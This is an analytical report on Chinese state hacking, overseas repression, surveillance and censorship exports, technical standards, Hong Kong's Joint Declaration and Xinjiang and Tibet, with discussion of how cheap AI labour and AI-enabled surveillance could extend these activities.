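American officials accuse Chinese state hackers of breaking into at least nine American telecoms companies, and others abroad, in a campaign known as Salt Typhoon. The hackers collected call records and listened to some conversations involving political figures, which was a serious breach but ordinary espionage.

A campaign called Volt Typhoon is more alarming because its apparent purpose was to prepare for sabotage. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that Chinese hackers had entered energy, water, transport and communications networks, in some cases at least five years earlier. The networks held few secrets, and the agencies concluded that the hackers wanted to be able to disrupt them during a crisis or war. China denies involvement in either campaign and accuses the United States of inventing Volt Typhoon to smear it. But the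 Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the infrastructure hacking at a private meeting and linked it to American support for Taiwan.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and some of the passwords Claude reported finding did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had released too little evidence for others to check its conclusions. China rejected the accusation.

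### Critics, Taiwan and other people's elections

Most of the known targets criticise the CCP or oppose its position on Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang or Hong Kong. The party's leaders regard foreign opinion on these subjects as "a matter of regime survival", according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's United Front Work* (2026). Much of this activity therefore extends the party's domestic political control abroad.

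There is less evidence that Beijing wants to change how other countries are governed. Canadian security officials consider it "party agnostic", meaning it supports whoever is useful or likely to gain power. Hogue contrasts this with Russia, which tries to convince people that democracy does not work. American intelligence agencies concluded that China considered trying to change the result of the 2020 presidential election but decided against it. They found that in 2022 it tacitly approved efforts to influence a handful of congressional races involving both parties.

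Taiwan is the main exception. Beijing tries to influence who governs the island, and its agents have recruited heavily in the armed forces. Taiwan prosecuted 64 people for spying for China in 2024, up from 10 in 2022.

Interference with narrow aims can still damage a democracy. If candidates who criticise Beijing lose invitations, donors and votes, parties have a reason to choose ones who stay quiet about China. China's interests have also grown to include foreign industries. In 2022, before the data-centre campaign, fake accounts attacked an Australian rare-earths company over a plant it planned to build in Texas. Beijing seems willing to interfere in almost any foreign debate that affects it, but it has shown little interest in replacing elected governments with one-party states.

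### What cheap AI labour would change

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that the operators the company caught were mostly adding AI to their usual routines. More AI-written posts would not necessarily bring more readers, because reach also depends on the audience an account already has. In February 2026 OpenAI described a Russian operator who generated seven tweets from one prompt. One tweet, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, received over 150,000 views, while another, posted by an account with 827 followers, received 57.

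Cheap AI labour would help much more with harassment, which needs to reach only its victim. Police teams now have to choose whom to pursue, and they usually choose prominent people. AI agents could read every post by every Chinese student abroad, identify the students' parents and send each family a tailored warning. Anthropic warns that AI may replace human enforcers. That could happen sooner abroad than at home, because officials already do much of the harassment abroad by message and telephone.

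AI could also do the slow work of building trust. In one of the campaigns disclosed in June 2026, operators posing as Chinese immigrants wrote to a YouTuber, encouraging him to talk about America's failures. They also planned Facebook identities with believable everyday lives. An AI system could maintain thousands of such friendships at once, where a person can manage only a few, and could target community leaders and junior politicians years before they became important.

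Software cannot physically return an exile to China, so Beijing still needs another government to cooperate, as Thailand did when it feared retaliation. If China dominated AI, many more governments might fear retaliation, and Beijing could openly ask them to hand over people it now has to harass in secret.

### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

Xi said in 2023 that overseas Chinese were the "primary agents" of United Front work abroad, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *PRC's Transnational Repression and Malign Influence 2025*. Statements like this encourage others to suspect millions of overseas Chinese who have nothing to do with United Front work, many of whom left China to get away from the CCP.

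In 2023 the media reported, apparently from leaked intelligence, that Han Dong had advised a Chinese diplomat to delay freeing two Canadians detained in China. Dong denied it but left the Liberal caucus. Hogue found that classified information supported his denial. That year Canadian police also announced that they were investigating whether two Chinese community centres in Montreal were serving as police posts for China. The centres denied it, lost funding and sued the police for defamation.

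The United States went further with its China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 to combat economic espionage. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, often for failing to disclose Chinese funding rather than for spying. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT a few months later. The department ended the programme in 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias.

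Such mistakes also help Beijing. The false stories about Chiu's register exploited a fear that Canada would treat Chinese Canadians as foreign agents, and every wrongful accusation makes that fear more reasonable. Cheap AI could make the problem worse, because democratic governments would use it too. A system that searched for links as loose as having attended the same event as a Chinese official would flag thousands of clubs and most of the people who run them.

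## Does China export surveillance technology and shape technical standards?

Chinese companies also sell other governments tools to watch and censor their own people. Anthropic argues that these exports have already helped autocrats stifle dissent, and that a CCP lead in AI could greatly strengthen repression around the world. Because these governments buy the tools willingly, this could happen without China threatening anyone.

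### Cameras and filters

The best-known product is the "safe city", which links street cameras to a police command centre. Software there can compare faces and number plates with watch lists. Huawei, Hikvision and Dahua are among the main Chinese suppliers. Their customers are usually interior ministries, police forces or city governments, many of them worried about crime. Chinese state banks have financed some of the sales. Ecuador used Chinese loans to build an emergency-response network with thousands of cameras, and in 2019 the New York Times reported that the footage also went to the country's domestic intelligence agency.

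The political scientist Sheena Greitens counted at least 80 countries that had adopted Chinese surveillance or public-security platforms since 2008. In *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (2020), she attributes this spread to buyers' needs as well as Chinese salesmanship. Her count includes democracies and gives little information about how police use the equipment.

Internet filtering is a separate business that uses equipment on internet providers' networks to inspect data as it passes. The equipment can often identify the site or app somebody is using, even when the content is encrypted, and can then block it, slow it down or record the visit. Providers used to buy simple software and load a list of banned websites, according to an expert quoted in The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall’s censorship* (2025). Now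 a government may pay a company directly to send a team and install a whole system.

### Who buys surveillance AI from China?

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals in facial recognition and related technology from 2008 to 2021. The researchers found the deals in sources the Carnegie Endowment had gathered, on surveillance companies' websites and in news about those companies. China made 250 of the deals and the United States 215. Of the 100 largest economies, 83 bought from Chinese companies and 57 from American ones.

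| Average deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all countries | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than autocracies and weak democracies did, partly because they are richer. Chinese sales were split almost evenly between the two groups, while American sales went mostly to mature democracies. China was about equally likely to sell other advanced technologies, such as robots, to either group. But after adjusting for wealth and distance, it was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias.

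Demand at home helps to explain China's strength in this trade. Chinese police forces gave their suppliers video from street cameras, which the companies used to train their software, and companies that won police contracts became more likely to export. Countries that received more Chinese foreign aid were no more likely to buy the technology. This counts somewhat against the idea that Beijing pushes surveillance on its clients, although Beraja and colleagues could not test for hidden export subsidies.

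The data come largely from public announcements, and companies may not announce their most embarrassing sales. A small trial and a national camera network each count as one deal in the main figures, and contract values were available for only about 5 per cent of deals.

### The Geedge leak

A leak in September 2025 revealed much more about one exporter, Geedge Networks. Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall, which filters China's internet, founded the company in 2018. Activists published about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and from MESA, a laboratory at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, many of Geedge's engineers, including its chief technology officer, came from MESA.

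Journalists and human rights groups had already spent months studying the documents. InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory, found that Geedge had contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and one country it could not identify. Geedge's products can cut off the internet in a region, locate individual users, infect their devices with malware and detect VPNs, which people use to get around censorship. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that Geedge helped Myanmar's junta block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Geedge, China's Foreign Ministry and China's internet regulator did not answer The Globe and Mail's questions.

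Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, compared the leaked files with actual censorship. They extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the files and tried to reach them from inside several countries. They found 113,796 blocked in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar, most of them missing from the lists that censorship researchers normally test. The results confirm that both countries block many domains, but they cannot prove that Geedge's equipment did the blocking, because the files mix information about customers with the company's own research and a failed connection can have other causes. The team could not run tests in Kazakhstan or Ethiopia.

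### Do the tools create repression?

Pakistan was censoring the internet before Geedge arrived. It installed a national firewall in 2018 with technology from Sandvine, a Canadian company, according to Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025). Sandvine left in 2023 amid growing scrutiny, and Geedge replaced it, apparently reusing some of the Canadian equipment. The new firewall also uses components from Niagara Networks, an American company, and Thales, a French company that says its software only manages licences. Pakistan's security agencies tap phones and messages through a separate system, supplied by German and Emirati companies, that can monitor more than four million people at a time.

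Repressive governments can also buy surveillance technology from companies outside China. The deals that Beraja and colleagues collected include an Israeli sale of investigative software to Brazil's federal police and a German company's security system for a bridge linking Hong Kong, Macao and mainland China. Of the 23 American companies in their data, only three had announced limits on such exports.

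But Chinese suppliers can undo the effect of foreign pressure. The United States put Sandvine on a sanctions list in February 2024 and removed it that October, after the company left several dozen countries and promised to concentrate on democracies. The pressure changed Sandvine's behaviour, but Pakistan had already found a Chinese replacement. According to The Globe and Mail, Geedge supplied the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia and Myanmar with technology they had not had before.

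The order of events suggests that repression usually leads to the purchase. Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, two years before Geedge began work there. Ethiopia became a customer around 2021, after war broke out in its Tigray region. Beraja and colleagues found a similar pattern across autocracies and weak democracies. When unrest in one of these countries was one standard deviation above its usual level, the country was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. The estimate is imprecise, but the pattern did not appear in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

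The technology's effects after it arrives are much harder to show. Among autocracies and weak democracies that bought relatively large amounts of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one of 21 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These counts are very small, and a ruler determined to stay in power may both buy cameras and rig elections. Beraja and colleagues accept this explanation for the decline in elections that accompanied Chinese imports. Elections also got worse in countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest, though that result is less certain.

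In ChinAI, Ding supports his comparison with early hopes for the internet by quoting two internet governance researchers, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller. They point out that the internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran, and argue that an internet built around state control "should be no more likely to increase the level of digital repression" in countries that have not already embraced authoritarianism.

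That last condition is consistent with part of Anthropic's argument. Being able to block Signal makes a junta better at repression, even if it was just as willing before. Yoo and Mueller's objection is stronger against the claim that China's exports will turn democracies into dictatorships, for which there is little evidence. Weak democracies are the hardest cases. An elected government facing large protests might use a camera network it had bought to catch thieves, and having the network could make a crackdown more tempting.

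### Who writes the technical rules?

Chinese companies and officials also help write technical standards, the agreed specifications that let equipment from different makers work together. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, develops many of the standards for telecoms networks. Governments and companies that pay for membership submit drafts to its study groups, which revise them until members reach a consensus. The standards are voluntary unless a country writes them into law.

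Internet standards mostly come from other bodies, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's basic protocols. Anyone can join the IETF, engineers take part as individuals, and governments have no special status. American companies have long been influential there. China has generally wanted a larger role for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where governments have more say.

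An ITU standard can matter most in poorer states, which often lack the specialists to write their own rules. They may copy the standard into regulations or requirements for public contracts. World Trade Organization rules also encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards. A company that helped draft a standard may already sell equipment that meets it, and may earn royalties if the standard requires its patents.

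In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Within its wider work on surveillance, the ITU has approved specifications for video surveillance systems and, in 2019, one for smart street lights, which can carry cameras. A specification can make it easier to store facial data and share it between systems without adding any privacy protection, though none of these requires a city to conduct surveillance. Human rights groups seldom take part in the ITU's technical work.

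China's most ambitious proposal was "New IP", a new design for the protocols that carry data across the internet, which Huawei presented to the ITU in September 2019. China's industry ministry and two state-owned telecoms companies supported it. Huawei said future services such as holographic calls would need a better network. Critics feared the design would make it easier for governments to identify users and cut them off. The IETF saw no need for it, the United States and European governments objected, and it never won agreement. Some of its ideas later reappeared in proposals with other names.

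China has had more success with narrow specifications that few others cared about than with a plan that rich countries noticed and opposed. A dominant Chinese AI industry might not need the ITU's approval, because if most of the world's cameras and software came from China, other manufacturers would have to match Chinese formats.

### Tools, ideas and remote control

There is strong evidence that Chinese censorship systems are sold abroad. Selling them is different from persuading a government to copy China's political system, and neither gives Beijing control of the equipment after the sale. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* goes further than the evidence of sales and argues that Beijing is systematically equipping foreign governments to reproduce its model. The company Geedge has links with a state laboratory, which make official support plausible.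 But Geedge also has its own commercial reasons to sell, and the contracts don't show that Beijing chose the buyers.

Some evidence suggests that China promotes its ideas abroad. Freedom House reported in 2018 that officials from 36 of the 65 countries it assessed had attended Chinese training on new media or managing information. According to InterSecLab, China promotes its approach abroad as "digital sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. Fang said in 2024 that Geedge was "promoting Chinese solutions and technologies globally". Governments can accept parts of this advocacy without adopting one-party rule. The trade data don't suggest that China requires buyers to change their political systems, since its companies sell so much to democracies.

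Remote control is the most worrying possibility and has the least evidence. According to Global Voices, InterSecLab found that Geedge's staff in China manage clients' systems remotely and that the company shared data about clients' internet users with students at MESA. The files that Sheffey and colleagues examined partly support this. MESA's files included long lists of web domains labelled with Geedge's code for Ethiopia, which the team thinks came from tapping networks. The lists suggest that information collected abroad reached a Chinese state laboratory, although they don't identify the people who visited the domains.

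Access of this kind could be used for repairs, product development or espionage. In 2018 Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's Chinese-built headquarters in Ethiopia had sent data to Shanghai every night for years. China and the African Union denied it. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. The newspaper found no evidence that the technicians were working for Beijing or that Huawei's leaders in China knew what they were doing. The Ugandan and Zambian governments appear to have used Chinese expertise for their own ends. There is no public case of Beijing taking over a client's surveillance system or switching it off to force a change of policy.

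### What better AI would add

Most camera networks record far more than officers can watch. Better AI could follow one person across thousands of cameras, connect those movements to messages and payments, and write a report for the police. Small or poor governments would benefit most because they have few trained analysts. Anthropic's point about human enforcers would then also apply in countries that China does not rule. A ruler who doubted the loyalty of his police would need fewer of them to find his opponents, though he would still need people willing to make arrests.

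China's domestic surveillance would probably help its companies keep a lead. InterSecLab thinks Geedge and its clients learn from each deployment, and Geedge has tested new features in Xinjiang. Software trained on the experience of many police forces could become hard for competitors to match. Western export bans would then have less effect, because the best product would already be Chinese.

More capable systems could also give China control that there is little evidence it has today. If a police force relied on AI hosted in China, the supplier could cut off its access, see whom it was searching for, or quietly change whom the system flagged. Governments could reduce this risk by running open-weight models on their own computers, but many might find it cheaper and easier to let the supplier run the system.

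If foreign police forces depended on Chinese AI, Beijing would have a new way to pursue its critics abroad. It could ask the police to search their cameras for a Uyghur exile, or perhaps run the search itself without asking.

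## Did China keep its treaty promises on Hong Kong?

Hong Kong is the best-known case of China promising in advance how it would treat people about to come under its control. Britain acquired the territory in stages during the nineteenth century, and its lease on most of the land expired in 1997. Britain and China agreed terms for the handover in the Sino-British Joint Declaration, which their prime ministers, Margaret Thatcher and Zhao Ziyang, signed in December 1984.

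### What China promised

China promised Hong Kong "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence, according to Refworld's text of the *Joint Declaration of the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain*. The city would keep its own laws, currency and customs territory, and would pay no taxes to Beijing. Its courts would have the final say in legal cases, and its government would be responsible for public order. Residents would keep their freedoms, including those of speech, the press, assembly and association. China said these policies would not change for 50 years, until 2047.

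The treaty's wording on democracy was much looser. The legislature would be elected, but Beijing would appoint the chief executive, who heads the government, after elections or "consultations" in Hong Kong. Hong Kong had little democracy under Britain, which appointed every governor and did not allow direct elections to the legislature until 1991.

The National People's Congress, China's parliament, turned the promises into law in 1990 by passing the Basic Law, which became Hong Kong's constitution at the handover. The Basic Law went further than the treaty by making universal suffrage the "ultimate aim" for choosing both the chief executive and the legislature. But it gave the congress's Standing Committee the final power to interpret the law, and Article 23 required Hong Kong to pass its own laws against treason, secession, sedition and subversion.

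### From the handover to 2026

China kept most of its promises at first. Its troops in Hong Kong stayed in their barracks, newspapers criticized the CCP, and every June thousands of people held a vigil for those killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which would have been impossible on the mainland. In 2003 Hong Kong's government proposed a security law under Article 23. About 500,000 people marched against it, and after a pro-business party stopped supporting the bill, the government withdrew it and Beijing accepted the decision.

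In 2014 the Standing Committee decided that voters could elect the next chief executive, but only from two or three candidates approved by a committee that Beijing could expect to control. Protesters occupied main roads for 79 days, and Hong Kong's legislature rejected the plan the following year. Many people in Hong Kong thought Beijing had betrayed the Basic Law, but it had probably not broken the Joint Declaration, which never mentions universal suffrage. Britain first alleged a serious breach in early 2016, after Lee Bo, who sold books critical of China's leaders, vanished from Hong Kong and reappeared on the mainland. Lee said he had gone voluntarily.

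The largest protests began in 2019 over a bill that would have let Hong Kong send suspects to mainland courts. Most marchers were peaceful, but some protesters threw petrol bombs and wrecked the legislature's chamber. Hong Kong's government withdrew the bill, but the protests continued. That November, pro-democracy candidates won control of 17 of the 18 district councils. Beijing imposed the National Security Law in June 2020.

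In March 2021 China also rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The public had directly elected 35 of the legislature's 70 members and now elects 20 of 90. A committee vets every candidate after a check by the national security police, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court, according to the *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026) from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. No pro-democracy candidate stood in the December 2025 election, and turnout was 31.9 per cent. Legislators elected under the new rules do not always obey the government. In September 2025 they voted 71 to 14 against its bill to recognise same-sex partnerships.

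Hong Kong finally passed its own Article 23 law in March 2024. The Safeguarding National Security Ordinance covers treason, insurrection, sabotage, sedition, espionage and "external interference", according to the UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2025). After a fire killed at least 168 people in the district of Tai Po in November 2025, police arrested a student for alleged sedition. He had set up a group that petitioned for an independent inquiry. Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe* (2026) reports that the police gained wider powers in March 2026 to demand passwords and seize property in security cases.

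### How the National Security Law works

Hong Kong residents first saw the text of the National Security Law when it took effect late on 30 June 2020. It created the offences of secession, subversion, terrorist activities and collusion with foreign forces, which carry a maximum penalty of life imprisonment. Collusion includes asking a foreign government to impose sanctions on Hong Kong or China. The chief executive chooses which judges may hear these cases, cases can be tried without a jury, and defendants find it hard to get bail. Beijing also has a security office in the city that can take over some cases.

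Article 38 extends the national security law to acts committed outside Hong Kong by people who do not live there. An American who lobbied Congress for sanctions could, in theory, be arrested while changing planes in Hong Kong. Many countries claim the right to prosecute foreigners who threaten their security from abroad, though usually for spying or terrorism rather than political lobbying. Hong Kong's police rely on Article 38 when they offer rewards for activists overseas.

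By early April 2026 the authorities had arrested 394 people on suspicion of endangering national security, prosecuted 208 and convicted 180, according to Ministry of State Security figures reported in The Standard's *Hong Kong marks six years of National Security Law with 394 arrests* (2026). That is a small number in a city of 7.5 million, although officials had originally said the National Security Law would affect only a "handful".

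Many more people changed their behaviour. Apple Daily, a popular newspaper that opposed the CCP, closed in June 2021 after police arrested its editors and the government froze its assets. The news site Stand News closed that December, on the day police raided it. The Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to disband in December 2025 by 117 votes to none, with four abstentions. In a survey that year, members of the Hong Kong Journalists Association gave self-censorship an average score of 1.8 out of 10, where zero was the worst.

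### The 47 democrats and Jimmy Lai

The largest case arose from an unofficial primary in July 2020, in which about 600,000 people voted to choose pro-democracy candidates. The organisers hoped to win a majority in the legislature and repeatedly vote down the budget, which under the Basic Law could force the chief executive to resign. Prosecutors charged 47 people with conspiracy to commit subversion. Most pleaded guilty, and the judges acquitted two of the others and convicted the rest. The judges held that subversion need not involve force, and that legislators would abuse their powers if they rejected budgets regardless of content to bring down the government.

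The other 45 received sentences of four to ten years in November 2024. In August 2026 the Court of Appeal let 11 of them take their cases to Hong Kong's highest court. biglychee points out in a local blog post, *In the courts* (2026), that Beijing can override that court by issuing its own interpretation of the security law.

In December 2025 three judges convicted Jimmy Lai, the British citizen who founded Apple Daily, of two counts of conspiring to collude with foreign forces and one of conspiring to publish seditious material. They found that he had openly sought foreign sanctions before the national security law existed and had continued afterwards in more "indirect, implicit and subtle" language. Prosecutors did not have to show that any government had acted on his requests. The judges said Lai "was not on trial for his political views", but also concluded that his only aim was the downfall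 of the CCP.

In February 2026 a Hong Kong court sentenced Jimmy Lai, aged 78, to 20 years in prison. He decided not to appeal (Infostart's *Elfogadta az ítéletet, börtönben halhat meg Jimmy Lai hongkongi médiamogul* (2026)). Three of his former editors received ten years each (The Standard's *Appeal hearing set for two former Apple Daily editors*). The government also wants to seize more than HK$120 million in assets linked to him (The Straits Times' *Hong Kong court hears government’s bid to seize millions in assets* (2026)). Judges have put off their ruling on the seizure by up to six months (The News International's *Jimmy Lai asset seizure gets postponed* (2026)).

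Hong Kong's courts still sometimes rule against the government. Weeks after Lai's sentencing, appeal judges threw out his separate fraud conviction, according to The Japan News' *A Hong Kong Court Quashes Fraud Conviction of Ex-Media Mogul Jimmy Lai* (2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office finds no evidence of government interference in commercial cases or in criminal cases unrelated to national security.

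But the security trials continue. In September 2026 three leaders of the group that had organised the Tiananmen vigils received prison sentences for inciting subversion. In November the activist Joshua Wong, one of the 47, received ten years for conspiring to collude with foreign forces (The Standard's *Chris Tang strongly condemns foreign attacks after Joshua Wong’s 10-year sentence* (2026)). He is appealing, according to ABC News' *Joshua Wong appeals his 10-year prison term in Hong Kong* (2026).

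### Did China break the treaty?

Britain called the 2020 law a clear and serious breach of the Joint Declaration. Since the 2021 electoral changes, it has held that China is in an "ongoing state of non-compliance". A minister repeated this position in November 2026 in the UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026).

The Chinese Embassy in the UK answers in *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK’s Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026) that the declaration was essentially about China recovering Hong Kong and gives Britain no right to interfere there. In 2017 a Foreign Ministry spokesman had gone further, calling the declaration a historical document with no practical significance.

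The treaty text gives Beijing some support. It set up a joint group of diplomats to discuss the handover, but gave the group no power to supervise Hong Kong and ended its work in 2000. Yet both governments agreed to implement the whole document and registered it with the United Nations in 1985, according to the Hong Kong Year Books' *Implementation of the Sino-British Joint Declaration* (1995). China's main promises applied only after the handover, so they would have been worthless if the treaty had expired then. Britain can object to a breach of the treaty without having a right to supervise Hong Kong.

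Beijing also defends the law by saying it restored order. The violence of 2019 did stop, and any government would have prosecuted arson. The Hong Kong Government's *HKSAR Government strongly condemns and firmly rejects the UK six-monthly report* (2026) adds that Britain has at least 14 national security laws and arrested nearly 4,000 people under its security and terrorism laws in the period to June 2026, mostly over support for a banned group. That fairly answers the claim that only autocracies restrict protest. But it does not explain why restoring order required jailing people who had organised a primary, or why Beijing made the law itself after promising that Hong Kong would handle its own public order.

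Britain has the better case that China broke its promises on political freedoms, but China has mostly kept its economic promises. Hong Kong still has its own currency, customs territory and seat at the WTO, all of which are useful to China.

### Why other agreements lasted

China's record of keeping agreements varies a good deal with the type of commitment, so Hong Kong does not show that it breaks every agreement once it is strong enough.

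| Commitment | What could happen if China broke it | Core interest at stake? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties settling land borders | Neighbours could revive old claims or shelter rebels | Less so once settled | Mostly kept |
| Interim border agreements with India (1993, 1996) and Bhutan (1998) | Depends on the neighbour's strength | Yes, territory | India and Bhutan accuse China of violations |
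| WTO rulings | The winner may get permission to raise tariffs | Seldom | Mostly followed, sometimes slowly |
| South China Sea award, 2016 | No formal penalty | Yes, territory | Rejected |
| Joint Declaration | "Consultations" with Britain | Yes, CCP rule | Economic promises mostly kept, political ones broken |

The WTO cases suggest that enforcement affects whether China keeps its promises. China lost a case over its rare-earth export quotas in 2014 and abolished them the next year. By the time it restricted rare earths again in 2025, the WTO's appeals body had stopped working. Even with enforcement, China could be slow to comply. It lost a case over foreign payment-card companies in 2012, but no American one received a licence to process domestic payments until 2020.

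Britain's weakness also made the Joint Declaration easier to break. Britain could not have defended Hong Kong by force even in 1984. The city's value to China protected it, but that value declined. Hong Kong's economy was equal to about 18 per cent of the mainland's in 1997 and under 3 per cent by 2020. Still, Britain's weakness does not fully explain the outcome, because China has kept its border treaties with Burma and Tajikistan, which are far weaker than Britain.

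A border treaty is easier to keep than the Joint Declaration because both sides keep benefiting from it. China gets a quiet frontier and recognition of its territory as long as it respects the line. Under the Joint Declaration, China received Hong Kong first and then owed 50 years of restraint, while Britain had nothing left to withhold. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it also affects other powers. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its soil, then seized Crimea in 2014. The United States left its nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying.

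We cannot tell from Hong Kong whether China acted because it had grown stronger or because it felt more threatened. Beijing accepted the withdrawal of a proposed security law in 2003 and imposed a harsher one in 2020. By 2020 Beijing had much less to lose economically, but the protests were also far more violent than in 2003, and some protesters wanted independence. As with China's border wars, the two explanations lead to opposite predictions about how China would act if it had AI superiority.

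### Promises made before China dominates

China might offer other governments assurances before any country dominated AI. It could promise not to use AI against their elections, or to keep selling them its best systems if they stopped restricting its access to chips. These offers would have the same weakness as the Joint Declaration, because the other governments would give up their leverage first and China would have to keep its word later, when it might face few consequences for breaking it.

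China would still have reasons to honour a trade agreement that kept making it money, but a promise to tolerate foreign criticism of the CCP, or to leave Taiwan's political system alone, would be much less reliable. Many Taiwanese already draw that conclusion from Hong Kong.

Governments could make such a deal safer by giving up their leverage in stages and keeping their own AI systems and chip supplies until China had done its part. That might work if China led by a year or two, but if it had a decisive strategic advantage, it could take whatever they had kept.

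China might also never admit to breaking its word. Beijing says it is still honouring Hong Kong's autonomy, and Xi said in the city in 2022 that there was no reason to change such a good system. A China that dominated AI could likewise keep its promises in name while deciding for itself what they meant. Other governments could object, but Britain's objections have not reversed the security law or the new election rules.

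## How has China treated the peoples of Xinjiang and Tibet?

Beijing made a promise to Tibet in 1951 similar to the one it made 33 years later in the Joint Declaration on Hong Kong. Tibet had governed itself since the Qing dynasty fell in 1912, although no major power recognised it as a state. After the PLA invaded, Tibetan delegates signed an agreement in May 1951 accepting Chinese sovereignty, and Beijing promised not to change Tibet's political system or the powers of the Dalai Lama. The promises did not cover Tibetans further east, who revolted when officials imposed land reform on them. The revolt reached Lhasa, the Tibetan capital, in 1959. Chinese troops crushed it, the Dalai Lama fled to India, and Beijing dissolved his government. Beijing says the rebels broke the agreement, while the Dalai Lama says his delegates signed it under duress.

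Xinjiang came under PRC rule with much less fighting. The Qing had conquered it in the 1750s, and local Muslims twice founded short-lived republics there in the 1930s and 1940s. The region's Nationalist commander went over to the Communists in September 1949, and the PLA marched in. Han Chinese, who make up over 90 per cent of China's population, were then about 6 per cent of Xinjiang's. Migration, much of it organised by the state, raised their share to 42 per cent by 2020.

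Beijing made Xinjiang an autonomous region in 1955 and Tibet in 1965. A 1984 law, translated in the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Regional Ethnic Autonomy Law of the People's Republic of China*, defines their autonomy. The head of an autonomous government must belong to the minority that exercises autonomy there, and schools with mostly minority pupils should teach in their own languages "whenever possible". A region may ask to alter or ignore an unsuitable order, and higher authorities must answer within 60 days. But its special regulations need Beijing's approval, and it must put the interests of the whole state first. These rules don't apply to the regional party secretary, who outranks the head of government and has nearly always been Han.

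### Mass detention in Xinjiang

Beijing describes its policy in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and the violence it cites was real. Riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people in 2009, most of them Han. In 2014 Uyghur attackers killed 31 people at a railway station in south-western China and 39 at a market in Urumqi. The government began a "Strike Hard" campaign that year, and in 2016 it moved Tibet's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, to Xinjiang. From April 2017 the authorities sent large numbers of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other mostly Muslim people to closed camps. Beijing calls these vocational training centres and says that people influenced by extremism learned Mandarin, law and a trade there.

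The UN human rights office, OHCHR (2022), published the most authoritative outside assessment of Xinjiang. Its staff studied Chinese laws and statistics, checked leaked police files where they could, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge. None of the 26 former detainees they interviewed had been free to leave or had seen a lawyer, and most were held for two to 18 months. Two-thirds of them described torture or other ill-treatment, such as being beaten while strapped to a chair. Some interviewees described rape. Beijing denies these accounts.

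The authorities often had little reason to suspect detainees of terrorism. A leaked list of 311 people from one district gives reasons for detention such as wearing a beard or veil, having too many children, and applying for a passport but not leaving the country. Xinjiang's regional rules did not authorise the centres until October 2018, about 18 months after the mass detentions began.

Police software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform helped officials choose whom to detain. It combined many kinds of personal data and flagged behaviour such as contacting people abroad or downloading religious material. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to the camps. That week may not have been typical.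 China called the leak a fabrication, but the UN human rights office judged a number of the leaked Xinjiang documents "highly likely to be authentic".

The other main estimates, as OHCHR reports them, vary a good deal in quality.

| Measure | Estimate | Source | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp detention, 2017–19 | Tens of thousands to over a million people | Estimates cited by a UN committee in 2018 | Beijing has published no total |
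| Share detained in some areas, 2017–18 | About 10–20% of minority adults | Researchers using leaked local records | These areas may not be typical |
| Births per 1,000 people | 15.88 in 2017; 8.14 in 2019 | Official yearbooks | How much of the fall was due to coercion |
| Labour transfers, 2014–19 | 2.76 million a year on average | Chinese government | Nobody knows how many workers could refuse |
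| Prison terms of five years or more (including life and death sentences) | 8,136 in 2016; 86,655 in 2017 | Xinjiang prosecutors | No breakdown by ethnicity or type of crime |

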